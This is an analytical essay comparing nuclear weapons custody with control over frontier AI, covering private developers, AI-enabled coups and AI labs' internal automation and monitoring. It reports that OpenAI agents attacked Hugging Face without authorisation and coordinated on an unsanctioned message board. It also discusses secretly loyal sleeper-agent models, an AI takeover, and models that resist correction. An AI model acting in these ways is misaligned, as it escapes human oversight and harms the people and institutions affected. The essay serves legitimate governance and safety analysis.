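A president could keep the decision to use nuclear weapons for himself because it hardly ever arose. No president has ordered a nuclear attack since 1945. People use frontier AI constantly, and much of that use now comes from agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks in many small steps. Anthropic's research and engineering agents alone made more than a billion decisions in August 2026, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. No board or minister could approve these one at a time. Like Aghion and Tirole's overloaded principal, they can only set rules beforehand and check a sample afterwards.

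Harmless uses of AI are also hard to tell from harmful ones. Klyman and Piliero note that a nuclear power station can run without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium, so inspectors can look for either activity. AI has no such clear sign of misuse, because the same model that helps chemists design a drug might help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. Someone has to judge the requests, and usually only the people running the service can see them.

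Continuous use also makes it harder for a superior to refuse the operator. On an ordinary day, Eisenhower could leave the bombs in their depots without doing any harm. If a tax office relies on a model, switching it off does harm within hours, and a superior who would suffer from refusing is more likely to accept whatever the operator proposes. The Commerce Department stopped Fable 5 three days after its release, when few customers can have depended on it, but might have hesitated after three years.

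On the other hand, constant use lets a developer see its models fail in small ways every day and correct them, whereas nobody has ever seen how bomber crews would behave after the destruction of Washington. A few decisions about AI are also still rare enough for senior people to keep for themselves, such as starting a very large training run, releasing a new model or connecting one to a weapon. Overall, continuous use probably favours operators, though it gives them more control over how a system is used than over whether it exists.

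### Private owners

The AEC held its weapons for the state, and its dispute with the Pentagon stayed inside one government, so Eisenhower could settle it by signing a directive. Most frontier models belong to companies. Klyman and Piliero cite a count in which companies built 51 notable models in 2023 and governments built two.

A company can turn down a contract or sue the government, and Anthropic did both. A company also has commercial aims that the AEC never had. AI Frontiers notes that developers have an incentive to make their models widely available because that is how they make money. Private ownership therefore makes it more likely that a government will depend on operators whose aims differ from its own.

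But a company lacks much of what would have made Strategic Air Command (SAC) hard to resist. Presidents had no substitute for SAC, whereas the Pentagon quickly found one for Anthropic. A company also has no armed force. If its executives defied a lawful order, the police could arrest them, seize the machines or have the electricity cut off, which no president could have been confident of doing to an air force with hydrogen bombs.

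The machines are probably the easiest part of AI for a state to reach. Large data centres are difficult to hide because they need so much electricity and cooling, and Klyman and Piliero estimate that the United States and China control more than two thirds of the world's supply of AI computing power. In a 2023 study, Mauricio Baker compared AI with nuclear arms control. According to Hatz's summary in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), he concluded that inspecting AI might become no harder than inspections already carried out under nuclear treaties, if inspectors concentrated on chips and governments developed the methods in time.

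The AI Frontiers article is less hopeful. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates production of the most advanced chips and relies on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Yet smugglers have reportedly moved large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips into China. Both views could be right, because smuggled chips may be enough to run a copied model but not to train the best new one in secret. A state would then have firm control over the companies that build and serve the largest models but only weak control over people running copies.

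A government that can choose among several developers can go to whichever one refuses the fewest of its requests. This reduces each developer's power over the government, but it also removes a check on what the government does.

### The people who could refuse

Nuclear control in the 1950s depended on many people. General LeMay could not have used a bomb without orders unless his crews obeyed him. The crews also limited their lawful superiors, at least in principle, because they could have refused to obey a president who had plainly lost his mind. A company's staff can similarly limit the people who legally control it, as OpenAI's directors found in 2023.

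*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could remove this limit. The paper considers future systems that surpass the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers. It starts from the premise that even a dictator needs soldiers to fight for him, civil servants to carry out his policies and workers to keep the economy going. If AI did those jobs, a small group might seize power without persuading nearly as many people. The paper names heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies as the most likely to do this, and says it could happen in an established democracy.

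In the simplest version, the AI is openly loyal to one person. A head of state might press for military drones and robots that follow his orders even when those orders are illegal. The armed forces would have reasons to be careful, but fear of falling behind an enemy could make them hurry. Once in power, the new ruler would have less to fear from a general strike, because AI could replace the strikers. Ordinary dictators also worry that their supporters will desert them, but he could replace his supporters with AI too.

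A second possibility is that the loyalty is hidden. Suppose the chief executive of an AI company has replaced most of his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He tells them to make the next model secretly loyal to him and to have that model pass the loyalty on to its successors. No other human needs to know. The army buys one of these models, tests it carefully, finds nothing wrong and puts it in charge of its robots. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar point out that researchers have already built demonstration models, called sleeper agents, that hide their aims until they can act on them.

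The third danger is exclusive access. A company's leaders might keep their most capable model to themselves, citing security, and run millions of copies of it. The copies could hack into robots the army already had, or design weapons without human engineers who might raise the alarm. The leaders might not need to control all the armed forces, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep the rest from intervening.

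If this is right, automation would take power from most of the people who now run systems day to day, such as engineers and soldiers, and give it to whoever instructs the AI. That person might be a company executive with no public authority. If it were a president, legal authority and de facto control would match more closely than they ever did in the 1950s. The locks and custody rules of that period protected the president against disobedient subordinates, and they would not stop a president from giving an illegal order to machines that always obeyed.

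### Objections to the argument

The argument depends on AI that can replace soldiers, and armed forces still need large numbers of people. AI is closer to replacing people in hacking. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Anthropic's Claude Mythos already reduces the number of people a group would need to cause targeted disruption. That seems plausible, but a coup requires much more than disruption, because a small group that could black out a capital city would still need people to patrol it.

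Secret loyalties may also be harder to arrange than they sound. Banerjee (2026), in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?*, thinks that defenders have structural advantages, though he says there is work to be done. He classifies secret loyalties partly by the range of conditions under which they appear. This suggests a trade-off, since a model that favours a plotter in more situations is more useful to him but also more likely to be caught in testing. However, a model that favours him in only one rare situation might still be enough for a coup.

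One reader of the report's summary on the forum LessWrong also thought that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar should worry as much about hackers as about leaders. Even if a company trusts only a few people with its AI, an outsider might take control of it by impersonating one of them or altering the training code. The people officially in charge could then lose control without noticing.

Another reader feared that the warning would backfire, because a leader who believed it might install his own allies at the AI companies so that anyone who seized power would be on his side. Someone pointed out in reply that only one small group can win such a contest, and that allies often turn against each other. That is a good reason for a leader to prefer shared safeguards, but the reader who raised the concern was probably right that some leaders won't see it.

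The most interesting suggestion was to let AI do the refusing. Developers often make "helpful-only" versions of their models, without the usual trained restrictions, for internal work and testing. A reader asked why they need to exist. If every version resisted attempts to misuse it, there would be nothing for a plotter to steal. A reply called this plausible, and proposed that developers make an unrestricted version only for a particular test and then delete it. (Outsiders would have to take their word for the deletion.)

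Such a model would take the place of the officer who refuses an illegal order, but it might also refuse a legal one. The D.C. Circuit worried about this in Anthropic's case. A third reader raised a longer-term problem, that if developers train a model to defend its values against interference, people may be unable to correct those values if they turn out to be bad. The always/never dilemma applies here too. Soldiers can also misjudge an order, but copies of a model share the same weights, so they could all make the same mistake at once.

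The last dispute was over whether preventing coups could do more harm than good by making an AI takeover more likely. Some readers thought that a human dictator would be less terrible than AI systems ruling for themselves, and might even prevent it. One reply was that a plotter would have to trust his AI with enormous power while having few humans to supervise it, since most would oppose him. If the AI had aims of its own, this would be its best opportunity to pursue them. The plotter might believe he was in charge, but only until the AI no longer found him useful. In that case, neither the plotter operating the AI nor anyone with legal authority over it would actually control it.

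### How much of the work AI already does

AI companies are the best place to look for signs of this kind of replacement, because they use AI most heavily. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its research and development work on AI. The figure, for August, comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* and uses a six-level scale developed by Epoch AI, an independent research organisation:

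| Level | What it means | Share of the work, August 2026 |
|---|---|---:|
| 5 | AI does the work fully autonomously | None |
| 4 ("leads") | AI does most of a task from a general instruction, with human oversight | 26% |
| 3 | AI does large parts of a task under close human direction | At least 64% |
| 0 to 2 | AI does less, or nothing | Under 10% |

The share for level 3 is calculated from Anthropic's statement that AI collaborated on more than 90 percent of the work.

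Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* puts Claude's share in February at below 1 percent. If the measure is sound, that is a remarkable change in six months. But according to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i dati*, Anthropic sampled a fifth of its activity each week in July and had an agent based on Claude classify about 15,000 tasks. Anthropic acknowledges that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries risk and that the industry has no standard method.

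The word "leads" is also easy to misread, because a person still gives the instruction and oversees the result. The number of tasks is also a poor measure of their importance. Choosing what to research next might be only 1 percent of a company's tasks but determine most of the others. If humans keep that choice, they may keep most of the real authority even when Claude does three quarters of the work.

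Outsiders have checked some of this. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, saw extensive private data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that the details could help other developers. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. It is encouraging that METR could publish this disagreement, but readers can't judge for themselves who is right.

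Anthropic's figures on oversight are at least as relevant to control. About 30,000 agents were working on its main internal platform at any one time in August. An automated monitor screened every action before it happened and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 that month. A second system reviewed the agents' work afterwards and, Business Today reports, sent about 50 high-priority cases a week to human reviewers. That is roughly one case for every 4.5 million actions.

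Besides the people who review such cases, engineers review the code that Claude writes. But The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported in June that this review had become the slowest step in the company's work. Reviewers who are holding up everyone else will feel pressure to read less carefully. And if Claude does most of the daily work at Anthropic, as the soldiers did at Site Baker, the engineers may gradually lose the skill they need to judge that work.

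A mass resignation would probably still cripple Anthropic today, as it would have crippled OpenAI in 2023. But the threat of resignation weakens as AI takes over more of the work, and it could weaken quickly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems went from about 20 percent success in 2024 to the top of the scale fifteen months later on CORE-Bench, which tests whether AI can reproduce the results of published research.

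### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for AI developers. The agents were being tested on their hacking ability, but OpenAI had not told them to attack Hugging Face. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they coordinated the attack over several days on a shared message board that OpenAI had not authorised. Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI worked out that its agents were probably responsible.

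OpenAI owned these models, ran them, knew how to change them and could switch them off. In principle it had all the powers that the president, the AEC and the Air Force had once divided. Yet for several days it did not control what the agents did, because nobody there had noticed what they were doing. A bomb in a depot stays where it is if everyone forgets about it, so the custody rules of the 1950s only had to govern what people did.

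To say that the agents had taken control from OpenAI would be an exaggeration. The company moved to contain them once it knew, and it later paused some of its training, as Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. But the ability to shut agents down is useful only if the company knows it has a reason to do so.

According to an extract in the discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on LessWrong, one agent concluded that another was probably behind some malicious uploads and decided not to take part. The attack went ahead anyway. A missile launch that needs two officers to turn their keys stops if either refuses, but when one agent among many refuses, the others can carry on without it. Refusals by AI would therefore protect people best if a task needed several agents to agree, or if the agent that refused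 could alert a human.

The investigators were two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, who spent six days in all at OpenAI's offices. They reported that they had noted everything OpenAI removed that mattered to their conclusions. A commenter on LessWrong still objected that OpenAI had set very restrictive terms for access and then taken credit for an independent investigation. He wanted outsiders to have the kind of access that American air-crash investigators get, required by law if necessary. This seems reasonable for an incident in which the company had failed to notice what its own systems were doing.

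### Whether nuclear comparisons mislead

Some critics would say that AI and nuclear weapons differ so much that the comparison does more harm than good. The AI Frontiers article describes the system for preventing the spread of nuclear weapons as an export cartel. A cartel works only if its members control something that nobody can get elsewhere, and the article argues that AI has nothing like plutonium or enriched uranium. It argues that effort spent on an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, would be better spent on ordinary standards like those that already exist for medicines, aviation and telecommunications.

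Klyman and Piliero also think the differences outweigh the similarities. They prefer agreements that restrict behaviour to ones that restrict equipment. One model is the US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, which limited how close the two navies could operate to each other, but not the ships they could have.

Hatz accepts most of the differences but doubts that they make the comparison useless. She reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that many of the ways they use it don't require the two technologies to be alike. Nuclear history supplies concepts, such as deterrence, that help people describe a new situation precisely. It makes bold proposals easier to discuss, because governments once seriously considered handing atomic energy to an international body. It also provides warnings. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, the American proposal for such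 a body, partly because it seemed designed to preserve the American lead, and a plan that froze one country's lead in AI would probably be rejected too. She thinks even finding that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is useful, because it explains how the two technologies differ.

Her argument is persuasive, but its standard is easy to meet. She searched for works that explicitly draw lessons from nuclear history, so it isn't surprising that they contain some. Other histories might supply concepts and warnings just as well. Klyman and Piliero mention Cambridge researchers who listed 55 analogies for AI, and a historian of banking or the telephone could probably make a good case for another.

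The critics mostly write about how weapons spread between countries. The absence of an AI equivalent of plutonium matters much less to the separate question of who controls the weapons a country already has. A board that cannot restrain its own staff has the same problem whether or not a rival can buy chips. Klyman and Piliero themselves borrow from this part of nuclear history. They recommend that rival countries share AI safety technology, as the Americans shared coded locks with the Soviet Union, and they quote the former White House official Jason Matheny calling for a "permissive action link for AI".

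The history of nuclear custody can mislead people into looking for a vault, a key and an officer who might disobey. A government that had learned only from the 1950s might guard a model's weights closely but pay little attention to who writes the model's instructions, what its updates change or what thousands of its agents are doing overnight.

The nuclear comparison also relies on a single history. Hatz reports that several of the scholars she reviewed worry about this, because nobody can rerun the past with one decision changed. If Truman had given Forrestal the bombs in 1948, the generals might have guarded them as obediently as they did ten years later, or one of the generals might have used the bombs in Korea.
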